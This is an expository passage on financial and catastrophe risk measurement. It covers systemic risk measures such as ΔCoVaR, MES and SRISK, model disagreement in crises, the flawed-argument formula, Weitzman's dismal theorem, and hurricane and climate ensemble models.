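The slope βᵢ comes from a quantile regression, which fits a line to the system's bad outcomes instead of its average ones. If a bank's weekly VaR is 8%, its median loss is zero and βᵢ is 0.3, its ΔCoVaR is 2.4%. ΔCoVaR measures only association, so a bank that suffers from the same shocks as everyone else can have a high ΔCoVaR even if its failure would harm nobody.

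Marginal expected shortfall (MES) reverses the condition. Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring Systemic Risk*, define it as the firm's own losses in the tail of the system's loss distribution:

MESᵢ = average of firm i's loss, given that the system's loss exceeds its VaR

With 1,000 days of data and a 95% level, the simplest estimate is the firm's average loss on the market's 50 worst days.

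Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, add the firm's debts. SRISK is the capital that a firm should expect to lack after a severe fall in the market:

SRISK = k × debt − (1 − k) × equity × (1 − LRMES)

Equity is the firm's market value, k is the capital it should hold as a share of its assets, and LRMES (long-run MES) is the share of its market value it is expected to lose in the crisis. V-Lab, a New York University website that publishes SRISK rankings, sets k at 8%, or 5.5% for European firms because their accounting rules differ. It defines the crisis as a 40% market fall over six months, while Brownlees and Engle used a 10% fall over one month.

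Suppose a bank has $950 billion of debt and a market value of $50 billion, and would lose half that value in the crisis. It would then have $25 billion of equity and $975 billion of assets. It should hold equity equal to 8% of its assets, or $78 billion, so its SRISK is the shortfall of $53 billion.

SRISK can understate the danger when a bank could have either a capital shortfall or a surplus in a crisis. If a bank would be $20 billion short in half of all crises and have $20 billion to spare in the other half, its SRISK is zero, but its average shortfall is $10 billion when surpluses are counted as zero. A 2020 Federal Reserve note finds that SRISK is generally too low compared with a measure that defines the shortfall properly.

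| Method | What it estimates | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ΔCoVaR | How much worse the system's bad weeks are when a firm is in distress | Share prices of the firm and the financial sector |
| MES | A firm's average loss when the market is in its tail | Share prices of the firm and the market |
| SRISK | Capital a firm would lack after a crash | The same prices, the firm's market value and debts, a chosen crash and a capital ratio |
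| Clearing payments | Who can pay whom after a loss | All debts between banks, plus each bank's other assets and debts |

### Six risk models that disagree in a crisis

All the price-based measures rely on an estimate of the tail, so any uncertainty about VaR carries over to them. In *Model risk of risk models*, Danielsson and three co-authors measured how much that estimate depends on the method. They used share prices from 1970 to 2012 for 439 US banks, insurers and other financial firms that had been among the 100 largest in some year. For each firm and day, they computed the 99% VaR from the previous 1,000 days using six methods: historical simulation, a simple moving average of volatility, the weighted average that RiskMetrics uses, GARCH with normal shocks, GARCH with Student t shocks, and extreme value theory. They then divided the highest of the six estimates by the lowest to get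 a risk ratio, which would be 1 if all the methods agreed.

The ratio averaged 2.26 across all firms and days. Each firm's highest ratio, on the day the methods disagreed most, was 7.62 for the median firm, below 23.14 for 95% of firms, and 71.43 in the most extreme case. In a summary for VoxEU, the researchers write that an analyst can have two models that both passed their backtests, one putting a portfolio's risk at $1 and the other at $10.

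The disagreement was worst in financial crises. The table gives the highest ratio in each period.

| Period | S&P 500 | JP Morgan | AIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 crash | 9.52 | 10.38 | 3.72 |
| 1990–91 recession | 2.06 | 3.82 | 1.97 |
| 1998 LTCM crisis | 4.73 | 3.33 | 3.27 |
| 2001 recession | 2.02 | 2.31 | 2.80 |
| 2007–09 recession | 6.74 | 6.90 | 13.89 |
| Average, 1974–2012 | 1.76 | 1.88 | 2.15 |

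The researchers also built 1,000 random portfolios of large financial firms and compared each crisis with the 12 months before it. Disagreement rose significantly in 1987, 1998 and 2008, while ordinary recessions had much less effect.

A high ratio doesn't prove that every method is wrong. Part of the increase is mechanical, because a method that reacts quickly to a jump in volatility will differ from one that averages over four years. The largest ratios may also be partly due to bad fits, since GARCH with Student t shocks sometimes produced implausibly heavy tails. A risk manager would need to know which method to trust before ignoring the other five, but no method was consistently the highest or the lowest, and all six are in wide use.

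Regulators' attempts to improve on VaR made the disagreement worse. The Basel Committee's 2013 proposal combined expected shortfall at 97.5% with overlapping ten-day returns. This raised the average ratio for the S&P 500 from 1.76 to 2.63, mainly because the overlap makes one bad day appear in ten successive observations.

For both MES and CoVaR, the models again agreed in calm periods and disagreed in crises. The ratios for MES were somewhat lower than for VaR, because the study computed MES at the easier 95% level. The ratios for CoVaR were higher on average than for VaR. Estimating CoVaR at the 99% level by counting days would take at least 10,000 observations, or 40 years of trading, because it depends on the worst 1% of days within another 1%.

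The study's most awkward finding for CoVaR is that a firm's ΔCoVaR moved almost exactly with its VaR over time, with a correlation mostly above 0.99. Because a firm's median loss is close to zero, the formula makes its ΔCoVaR roughly β times its VaR, so the two rise and fall together if β stays the same. Adrian and Brunnermeier found only a weak link between the two across firms, which is consistent with this result because β differs from firm to firm. For example, two banks with the same 8% VaR but βs of 0.3 and 0.1 have ΔCoVaRs of 2.4% and 0.8%.

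So ΔCoVaR could add information about which firms matter most, but little about when danger is rising. Even the ranking is imprecise. At the end of 2006, Goldman Sachs had a higher estimated ΔCoVaR than American Express, the insurer MetLife and the bank SunTrust, but the 99% confidence intervals overlapped widely.

The study also criticizes the probabilities these measures use. A rich country has a financial crisis about once every 43 years, whereas a daily loss at the 99th percentile occurs two or three times a year. A model tuned to those daily losses is based on very little data from crises.

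### Do the measures rank firms usefully?

The best evidence that they do comes from Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret (2024), who tested ΔCoVaR, MES and SRISK on US financial firms from 1927 to 2023 in *Systemic Risk Measures*. Two of the three helped invent the measures. For each of nine periods of stress since 1959, they took firms' scores from the quarter before it began. Firms with higher scores generally later had more volatile shares and lower returns, especially if they were banks. Their lending also grew more slowly.

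They then tried to predict which banks would fail within a year, in a sample of 1,131 banks that included 51 failures. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failing bank above a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5. SRISK, measured relative to the bank's market value, scored 0.911. Leverage alone, calculated using the market value of the bank's equity, scored 0.887, and the ratio of equity to assets in the bank's accounts scored 0.815. The measures that used no information on debt scored lower than all three.

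SRISK therefore owes most of its success at predicting failures to leverage. In a second test, the researchers added the measures to an existing model built mainly on banks' accounts, which scored 0.841 alone. Adding both MES and market leverage raised the score to 0.898, and adding only the accounting equity ratio raised it to 0.892. Among banks that failed, however, ΔCoVaR and MES, which use share prices, began to rise six to eight quarters before the bank's last regulatory filing, whereas the leverage measures stood out only in the last three quarters.

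Brownlees and Engle calculate that the firms with the highest SRISK in the first quarter of 2005 included the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and the investment banks Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers. Within four years, Lehman was bankrupt, a rival had bought the distressed Bear Stearns, and the government had taken control of both mortgage companies. SRISK also modestly improved predictions of how much emergency support each firm would take from the Federal Reserve, raising the share of variation explained from 18.2% to 21.5%.

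SRISK missed two of the most important cases, Citigroup and AIG. Both looked adequately capitalised by this measure until July 2007, and they went on to suffer the two largest losses on mortgage CDOs. SRISK uses the debts on a firm's balance sheet, so it left out the protection AIG had sold.

The system-wide total gave no advance warning either, because it began to rise only when the crisis began. It stayed close to $100 billion from January 2005 to July 2007, quadrupled over about the next six months, and peaked at about $800 billion after Lehman's failure. The rankings, however, were informative two years before the crisis.

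### Why prices stay calm while vulnerability builds

A VaR limit allows larger positions when volatility is low. In the earlier example, the funds held $100 billion of one security and had a VaR of $2.33 billion. If several quiet years halve the daily volatility to 0.5%, the funds can hold $200 billion with the same VaR. If the same bad news then takes 3% off the price, they must sell $80 billion the next day, and under the same assumptions the price ends 30% lower instead of 7%. Real buyers would probably step in before the price fell that far, but the comparison doesn't depend on the exact figures.

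Calm periods encourage risk-taking that makes the next crisis worse, which economists call the volatility paradox. Adrian and Brunnermeier, writing for the New York Fed's blog, add that people also become complacent because extreme observations are rare, so risk seems under control after a run of good years.

Measures that include debt can be wrong in the same way if they value equity at market prices. In a boom, the market value of the bank with an SRISK of $53 billion might rise from $50 billion to $80 billion, while its expected loss in a crisis falls from 50% to 40%. Its SRISK would drop to $32 billion, even though it had repaid no debt.

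Adrian and Brunnermeier's remedy is to predict future ΔCoVaR from firms' current characteristics. Higher leverage, larger size, more reliance on short-term borrowing and a long run of high share valuations all forecast a higher ΔCoVaR up to two years later. During the credit boom of 2003–06, the ordinary measure was low while this forward-looking version was high. Its values at the end of 2006 explained more than a third of the differences between firms' ΔCoVaRs during the crisis, while forecasts based on VaR explained none. This shows that balance sheets contained information that recent prices lacked, although the test covers only one crisis and the ΔCoVaR it predicts is itself estimated from share prices.

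Leverage is also an incomplete measure of risk. The simple ratio of capital to assets omits off-balance-sheet commitments, such as AIG's, and Bookstaber points out that it does not show how soon debts fall due. Bear Stearns and Lehman had financed much of their business with very short-term loans, which lenders could refuse to renew.

One firm's leverage also doesn't show who else owns the same assets. LTCM knew how many Danish bonds it held, but not how many were held by investors who were about to lose money in Russia. Bookstaber therefore wants regulators to collect data on the positions and borrowing of all large investors, because no single firm can or should see them. With that data, a supervisor could estimate how much selling a given fall in prices would force and compare it with what the market normally absorbs. In October 1987, a supervisor making that comparison would have found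 the $8 billion backlog over the weekend.

Such data can reveal a vulnerability years before anything triggers it. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said in 2018 that the leverage of pension schemes' gilt funds needed monitoring, four years before the funds had to sell.

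## Model uncertainty: the chance that the calculation is wrong

The Bank of England knew to watch the gilt funds' leverage because it already understood how borrowing could force them to sell. A risk model depends on the same kind of knowledge, because under Premise 5 it must include every way the loss can arise.

*Risk Management Failures* (Stulz, 2008) describes how many hedge funds in 1998 held high-yielding Russian government debt, protected themselves against a default, and sold roubles forward to remove the currency risk. The banks that had agreed to buy the roubles were often Russian, so the trade was riskier than it looked. When Russia defaulted that August, many of those banks collapsed, leaving the funds exposed to the rouble just as it fell.

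### Parameters, models and missing hazards

An analyst with the right kind of model can still estimate its parameters badly, and a confidence interval gives some idea of how far off the estimates might be. If several models are plausible, as with the six market-risk methods that diverged in crises, the analyst can run them all and see how much the results differ. Neither check would have helped the hedge funds if every model they tried assumed that the Russian banks would pay.

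Jorion (2009), in *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis*, sorts the failures of 2007 and 2008 in a similar way. "Known unknowns" are weaknesses that risk managers know models can have. UBS, for example, treated AAA mortgage tranches like AAA company bonds. "Unknown unknowns" are events outside most people's scenarios, such as the sudden restrictions on short selling (selling borrowed shares) in September 2008, which disrupted many hedges. Jorion adds that contagion like that after Lehman's failure turns measurable risk into unmeasurable "Knightian uncertainty".

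The distinction between risk and uncertainty comes from the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he uses "risk" for chances that can be measured by grouping similar cases. A champagne maker can't tell which bottles will burst, but since a nearly constant share of them do, the maker can treat the loss as a cost, like labour. Fire insurers do the same by pooling many buildings. Knight reserves "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form a group of similar instances to count, because the situation is "in a high degree unique".

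Knight observes that people facing a one-off decision still turn their opinion into odds, and that for a single isolated case it makes no practical difference whether the odds came from counting. He did not show that probabilities are useless in such cases, though people often cite him as if he had. His distinction concerns how much evidence supports a number, and very little supports the numbers in the rest of this section.

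### The flawed-argument formula

Scientists sometimes calculate extremely small probabilities for disasters that have never happened. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The probability that matters also includes the chance that the argument is flawed:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

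Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion, but a reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw contributes 1 in a million to the reader's estimate, and the report's own calculation adds only about 1 in a billion. The total is just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

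The true flaw rate is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though patients' lives depend on the arithmetic.

A flaw can also lie in the model or the underlying theory. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His calculation left out the heat supplied by radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered, so he could not have listed it as a possible source of error.

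Particle colliders are the main test case because some critics feared that they might create black holes or a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One analysis put the risk from such matter at the Brookhaven collider in New York below 2 in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist at CERN, the European laboratory, spoke of a black-hole risk below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to justify acting on such a number at face value.

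If a calculation puts a probability below 1 in a billion, an error can't have made the estimate too high by more than that tiny amount, because the true probability can't be less than zero. The error could have made the estimate too low by far more. Only near the middle of the scale is there about as much room for error in either direction.

The harder objection is that nobody can justify the last two numbers in the formula. In the table, those two numbers vary while the report's figure stays at 1 in a billion.

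| Chance that the argument is flawed | Disaster if flawed: 1 in a million | Disaster if flawed: 1 in 1,000 | Disaster if flawed: 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 900 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 90 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The answers in the table differ by a factor of almost a million. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea how likely disaster is if the calculation is flawed. That chance is roughly what a reader would have believed without the report, and most flaws, such as a misplaced factor of two, would leave the planet as safe as before. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the engineers who worried about the space shuttle Challenger had no large trials to draw on either, and that decision-makers have to use rough estimates when they can't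 avoid a choice. That is a good reason to attempt the estimate, but it doesn't make 1 in a million any better founded than the other answers. The formula does show that a reader should not simply accept 1 in a billion.

A second independent argument can strengthen a safety case. If two independent arguments each support the figure of 1 in a billion, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. The total risk in the example then drops to about 2 in a billion. A 2008 study of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN used this approach. It argued that black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't probably couldn't lose their electric charge either, and that stable, neutral ones dangerous to the Earth would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The gain is smaller if the arguments rely on the same physics.

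### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman found a case in which uncertainty about a model has an even larger effect. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asks how much people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in about two centuries. The "dismal theorem" needs four premises:

1. Future consumption C, after subtracting climate damage, is random. In the simplest version its logarithm follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s.
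2. Nobody knows s. People estimate it from a finite amount of data, starting from a prior that favours no particular scale.
3. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to poorer people, without limit. In the usual formula its value is C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk and is often about 2.
4. Nothing stops C from falling arbitrarily close to zero.

If s were known, the average of C^(−η) would be finite. When s is unknown, the forecast has to average over all possible values of s, including very large ones, which turns the normal distribution into a Student t with a heavy tail. More data make the tail thinner, but it remains a power law for any finite amount of data.

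Suppose η = 2 and the tail index is 10, which makes the tail thin by the standards of financial markets. Far enough into the tail, doubling the fall in the logarithm of consumption divides its probability by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. One such doubling, from 1% of today's consumption to 0.01%, makes an extra unit of consumption 10,000 times as valuable. The next multiplies the value by 100 million but again divides the probability by only about 1,000. The average value of an extra unit therefore has no upper limit, and people should apparently give up almost anything today to protect the future.

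Weitzman makes the infinite value finite by setting a minimum level of consumption. He bases it on the value people place on civilisation's survival, measured by how much they would pay to reduce the risk of it ending. If that value is 100 times annual consumption per person, the minimum is 1% of today's consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, the minimum is 0.1%. Economists can't determine from data which minimum to use. Suppose consumption will stay at today's level except for a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling to the minimum. That chance doubles the value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption if the minimum is 1%, and multiplies it by about 100 if the minimum is 0.1%.

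### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied that the theorem's conditions rarely hold. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he disputes premise 3 with the example of an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's utility function, people should pay even if the chance of impact were 10⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, but real societies tolerate tiny risks of extinction when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

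Nordhaus also questions whether the tail is heavy enough. If consumption itself, rather than its logarithm, has a power-law tail, the average is finite as long as η is below the tail index of 1/C. (Nordhaus sets the threshold one higher, apparently because he mixes two definitions of the exponent.) Using falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, he estimates an index of 4.2, well above 2. For falls of more than 70%, however, the estimate is 2.4 with a standard error of 0.75, so the data don't rule out an index below 2. The most extreme of those observations all come from Liberia, which could still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid, whereas a global collapse would leave no outside help.

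Nordhaus's third point is that no policy follows from the theorem, because an unlimited expected loss doesn't justify spending money if no action would prevent the worst outcomes.

Weitzman (2009) had already answered an earlier version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. He accepts that his method of combining 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide is debatable. He had estimated about a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually cause more than 10 °C of warming, and says his argument would hold even at 2%. He adds that Nordhaus's own models use the same type of utility function. Those models also use a damage formula chosen for mild warming to estimate damage from extreme warming, mostly because economists are familiar with it.

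Any plausible limit on losses removes the infinity, but the answer still depends on unmeasured extremes. Nordhaus illustrates the difference with rules on how far to build from an earthquake fault. As planners consider ever rarer earthquakes, the safe distance may settle at some figure, perhaps slowly, or it may grow from 200 metres to 400 to 1,000 without settling. He doubts that climate change belongs to the second type, but he accepts that rare outcomes can strongly affect the answer in the first.

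### Had anyone foreseen the black swans?

In the *Prologue to The Black Swan*, Taleb defines a black swan as an outlier with an extreme impact, which people explain only afterwards. It is an outlier because "nothing in the past can convincingly point to its possibility". If that is right, no search for missing hazards would find a black swan.

Most of the events famously called black swans do not qualify, because there were precedents or warnings. Before the attacks of September 11, bombers had already struck the World Trade Center in 1993, and US intelligence officials had warned the president on 6 August 2001 that Bin Laden was determined to strike inside the country. Three years before the 2008 financial crisis, the economist Raghuram Rajan told central bankers that financial innovation had made a catastrophic meltdown more likely. In 2007, virologists in Hong Kong warned that coronaviruses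 in horseshoe bats could cause a new outbreak like SARS, and Taleb has denied that the Covid pandemic was a black swan.

These warnings look better in hindsight than they did at the time. None came with a date or a reliable probability, and a fair test would also count the many expert warnings of disasters that never happened. Taleb's claim is therefore defensible only in the narrower sense that counting past events would not have given a usable frequency. But historians, engineers or virologists may well have listed a hazard that is missing from a bank's model, and asking them takes little effort.

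### What a large loss proves

Stulz argues that a huge loss does not prove that risk managers failed. Suppose that at the start of 1998 LTCM's managers faced a 99% chance of gaining 25% and a 1% chance of losing 70%. The expected return is 24%, so accepting the gamble could be sensible despite the possible loss. If the chance of the loss was really 25%, the expected return falls to about 1% and the gamble is terrible. Stulz argues that we cannot tell from the 1998 loss which probability was correct, because it happened only once.

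LTCM's loss in 1998 is evidence for a 25% annual chance of loss over a 1% chance, because it was 25 times as likely under the higher figure. Its profits in each of the four previous years are weaker evidence for the 1% figure, under which they were about three times as likely. Together, the five years favour the 25% figure by roughly eight to one, if the risk was the same every year. It probably wasn't, because LTCM returned about a third of its capital to investors at the end of 1997, which raised its leverage. A manager who began with strong reasons to believe the 1% figure could reasonably keep believing it.

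Repeated forecasts are easier to refute. Jorion concludes that UBS's risk system was flawed because it had 29 breaches in 2007. If the model had been accurate and the days independent, the chance of that many breaches would have been about 10⁻²¹.

A single event can be strong evidence against a forecast that gave it a very small probability, but decades without one do little to confirm the forecast. Suppose one model gives a flood an annual probability of 1 in 10,000 and another gives it 1 in 100. A century without a flood would favour the first model by less than three to one, while a single flood next year would favour the second by 100 to one.

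Ord and colleagues suggest testing the model on smaller, more common disasters, for which it should also give probabilities. This can expose a bad model, but a model that passes may still be wrong about rarer events. The three tail shapes in the earlier example agreed on 100-day losses and disagreed widely on 100-year ones. The forecaster also has to define the event. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019) points out that a "collapse" has no typical size under a heavy tail, so a forecast of one can't be tested unless it names a threshold.

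Some published figures cannot be tested this way. At the end of 2007, Deutsche Bank reported that it needed €13,611 million of capital to cover a year's losses with 99.98% confidence, which allows one failure in 5,000 years. Jorion thinks the figure was accurate to within several billion euros at best.

Risk models still have value. Rowe (2013), in *Risk Management Beyond VaR*, agrees with Taleb that using a fitted curve's tail to describe unseen losses is dangerous. But he remembers that before VaR, committees approved dozens of separate trading limits with no idea how much risk they added up to.

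### Records that only survivors can keep

Data can also be biased because they leave out disasters. Imagine 1,000 investment funds, each with a 5% chance of collapsing every year. After ten years, about 600 remain. An analyst who studies only these has 6,000 fund-years without a collapse, and the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.05% a year, a hundredth of the true rate. The arithmetic is correct, but the sample excludes every fund that collapsed. Adding the records of the collapsed funds would fix the error.

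Historical records cannot show how often a disaster happens if it would leave nobody to keep them. Physicists had argued that colliders were safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and other bodies for billions of years without destroying them. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that people would always find their own planet intact, however common such destruction was elsewhere. By then, according to Ord and colleagues, the Brookhaven collider had run for five years on a safety report that did not account for this.

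Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument by using the date of Earth's formation, which our survival doesn't guarantee. If planets were often destroyed, most observers should live on ones that formed early in the universe's history, before disaster struck. Earth formed fairly late, so they concluded that the risk from colliders was below 1 in a trillion per year, although this relies on a model of when planets form. Near misses and partial disasters are also useful evidence, because people survive to record them.

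### Choosing without a single probability

Some decisions don't need an exact probability. Suppose a town is choosing a sea wall. The table gives the total cost of building and flood damage, in millions of dollars, under three possible futures.

| Wall | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 60 | 300 |
| Medium | 40 | 45 | 150 |
| High | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If a model gives the three futures probabilities of 95%, 4% and 1%, the low wall has the lowest expected cost, about $15 million. A planner who ignores probabilities and minimises the worst possible cost will choose the high wall. A planner can also minimise the largest regret, which is the extra cost compared with the best wall for the future that occurs. The largest regret is $200 million for the low wall, $90 million for the high wall and $50 million for the medium wall, so this planner will choose the medium wall.

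Robust decision making, developed at the RAND Corporation, applies this kind of comparison on a larger scale. Analysts test each plan in hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and revise it until it performs acceptably in most of them. Only at the end do they consider probabilities, when they calculate how likely those conditions would have to be for another plan to be better. If only the mild and severe futures are possible, the medium wall is better than the low one when the probability of the severe future is above one in six. People who can't agree on an exact probability may still agree on whether it is above one in six.

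*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), which Taleb co-wrote, argues that when an option could cause ruin, doubts about a model should lead to more caution, because wider uncertainty makes ruin more likely. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) discusses a related argument by Grant and Quiggin that, if most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis limited to known risks will make the less understood option look better than it is. However, deciding how much extra caution this justifies requires choosing a weight for outcomes nobody has listed, which is as hard as choosing the last two numbers in the flawed-argument formula.

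If the model's probabilities are right, choosing the medium wall for its robustness costs the town $26 million more on average than choosing the low one. Insurers also can't use these rules to set a premium, which requires an expected loss. The results depend heavily on which futures the analyst includes. If the analyst adds an extreme flood that would cost $900 million with the low wall, $800 million with the medium one and $400 million with the high one, the regret rule switches to the high wall, however unlikely that flood is.

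## Simulating extremes that have never been observed

Instead of extrapolating from past claims, an insurer can estimate the expected loss from a disaster missing from its records by building a model of how the disaster happens, running it thousands of times and calculating the loss from the results.

The simulated years substitute for a long historical record that doesn't exist. The method works only if the modeled mechanisms still hold at the extreme. The laws of motion are the same in a record-breaking storm as in a mild one, but weather models also use approximate rules for clouds and soil moisture, which scientists tuned to more ordinary conditions. Engineers also have much less evidence of how roofs perform in the worst winds than in moderate ones.

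Simulation is most reliable when the disaster would be a new combination of familiar parts, such as a hurricane of known strength hitting a city that such storms have not hit before.

### From storm to insured loss

Karen Clark built the first catastrophe model for insurers in the 1980s, and told Johnson (2017), in *Cat Models Impact After Hurricane Andrew*, that the structure of these models has not fundamentally changed. A hurricane model has four parts:

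1. **Event set.** The modeller fits distributions to the frequency, path, size, speed and central pressure of past storms, then draws tens of thousands of artificial storms from them. Each has an annual probability.
2. **Hazard.** Equations for the wind around a storm give the peak wind at every insured address.
3. **Vulnerability.** A damage curve converts that wind into the share of a building's value lost, depending on its materials, age and height.
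4. **Insured loss.** The program applies each policy's deductible and limit, then adds up the payments.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 identical houses worth $200,000 each, with a $4,000 deductible, and the event set contains only three storms.

| Storm | Annual probability | Damage to each house | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 in 20 | 4% | $40 million |
| Strong | 1 in 100 | 15% | $260 million |
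| Very strong | 1 in 500 | 40% | $760 million |

Multiplying each payment by its probability and adding the results gives an expected loss of $6.1 million a year, or about $610 per house. A storm costing at least $260 million occurs about once every 83 years. A 20-year claims record has a 79% chance of containing neither of the two larger storms, and an insurer relying on such a record would expect to lose only about $2 million a year.

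The model still extrapolates, because the probability of a very strong storm depends on a curve fitted to past hurricanes. However, hurricane records cover far more coastline and time than one insurer's claims, and the model uses the houses that stand there today.

### Hurricane Andrew

When Clark founded the modelling firm AIR in 1987, the costliest hurricane US insurers had paid for was Alicia in 1983, at about $1 billion. The industry thought the largest possible loss was about $7 billion, according to Intelligent Insurer, while AIR's model put it at $60 billion.

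Hurricane Hugo then cost insurers about $4 billion in 1989. Its strongest winds had crossed a thinly populated area well north of Charleston, but the industry kept its maximum loss estimate at $7 billion, as PropertyCasualty360 (2016) reports. Claims data covered only the path Hugo took. A model could move the same storm down the coast and recalculate the damage, but it needed the locations of the houses. Reinsurers at the time asked only for premiums by state and line of business, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2012).

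Andrew hit south Florida on 24 August 1992. About four hours later, AIR told its clients by fax that insured losses could exceed $13 billion. Clark recalls one underwriter at Lloyd's of London dismissing the damage as "a few mobile homes and an Air Force base".

| Estimate | Insured loss |
|---|---|
| Industry's largest possible hurricane loss, before Andrew | About $7 billion |
| Early industry projections for Andrew | Mid-single-digit billions |
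| Published estimate on 5 September, Florida alone | $7.3 billion |
| AIR's model, hours after landfall | Could exceed $13 billion |
| Final loss | $15.5 billion |

The early projections come from Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) and the September figure from the Los Angeles Times (1992). Eleven insurers became insolvent, according to Verisk, which now owns AIR. Florida had gone 17 years without a major hurricane, so recent claims there included no comparable losses.

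Much of this history comes from Clark and AIR, who were selling a model, but the newspaper's figure confirms that other estimates were still far too low nearly two weeks after the storm. Andrew's path and strength were already known, so AIR's success tested only the model's wind, damage and insurance calculations. It provided no evidence that the event set gave such storms the right frequency. In November, Clark (1992) argued in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* that Andrew was far from the "Big One" and should not have surprised anyone.

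### Katrina and the missing levees

According to Verisk's retrospective on Hurricane Katrina, many insurers ran catastrophe models themselves by 2005 but still relied heavily on firms such as AIR to explain the losses. Most of the modelling firms' first estimates of Katrina's insured loss were between about $10 billion and $25 billion, but insurers eventually paid about $41 billion.

During Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the levees around New Orleans failed and water covered about 80% of the city. Risk models at the time calculated wind damage and, more crudely, coastal flooding from the sea, but they generally did not simulate levee failures. Floodwater stood in buildings for weeks, and shortages of labour and materials then raised the cost of repairs. Standard household policies excluded floods, but many commercial policies covered them.

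Simulating more storms would not have corrected the estimate, because none of them would have broken a levee. Premise 5, that the model covers the ways a loss can arise, failed. The missing hazard was already known. In July 2004, emergency planners had rehearsed their response to a fictional Hurricane Pam that flooded New Orleans.

### Alternative histories of the weather

Climate scientists can simulate weather with a climate model instead of drawing storms from fitted distributions. Weather is chaotic, so two runs of the model that start almost identically soon produce different storms and heatwaves in the same climate. A large ensemble is a set of many such runs.

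McKinnon and Simpson (2022), in *How Unexpected Was the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave?*, used 50 climate model runs covering 1850 to 2020, or 8,550 simulated years. Their study produced the longest finite return period given earlier for that heatwave. To check that the simulated places were comparable, they matched each weather station to places in the model whose temperatures had similar skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are). In the observed records, stations with more positive skewness had more extreme heat in 2021, relative to their normal variation, with a correlation of 0.76.

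For all but one station, at least some matching places in the model produced heat as extreme as in 2021. The study then used the simulation to test extrapolation at 351 places where the model had produced heat at least four standard deviations above average. At each place, it fitted a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution to 71 other simulated years, usually the years just before the event. The fit passed a standard test at 350 places, but at 64% of them it gave zero probability to heat that the model had produced. The study had already removed the warming trend, so a distribution that fits well can give zero probability to a possible event even when the climate is not changing.

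Weather centres also produce alternative histories when they make seasonal forecasts. They regularly run dozens of forecasts for the coming season, each starting from slightly different conditions. After a few weeks the runs no longer track the real weather, but each is a version of the season that could have happened. The UNSEEN method, short for "unprecedented simulated extremes using ensembles", is based on pooling these runs. De Valk and van den Brink's 8,000-year archive came from such forecasts.

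In 2017 a team led by Vikki Thompson at the UK Met Office applied UNSEEN to winter rainfall, after storms in 2013–14 broke records and flooded the Thames valley. The team pooled well over a thousand simulated winters. The team found a 7% chance each winter that at least one month would break the rainfall record for south-east England, and a 34% chance of a new record in at least one of several regions of England and Wales. To check the model, the researchers repeatedly drew samples from the simulations, each as long as the real record, and confirmed that the observed mean, spread, skewness and kurtosis fell within the range of the samples.

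That check can reject a model that simulates ordinary winters as too dry, but it is unlikely to reject one that is wrong only about the 1,000-year storm.

Ensemble boosting concentrates computing time on extremes. Scientists pick the worst events in an existing simulation and rerun the model many times from shortly before each one, with tiny changes to the starting conditions. In 2023 Erich Fischer and colleagues at ETH Zurich used it to simulate Pacific Northwest heatwaves hotter than the real one. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) describes a related method that searches for the most effective changes instead of trying them at random. Small changes to the conditions before Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north over the Atlantic in 2022, gave the simulated storm a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west into the US coast in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure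 was more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's, and lower pressure generally means a stronger storm.

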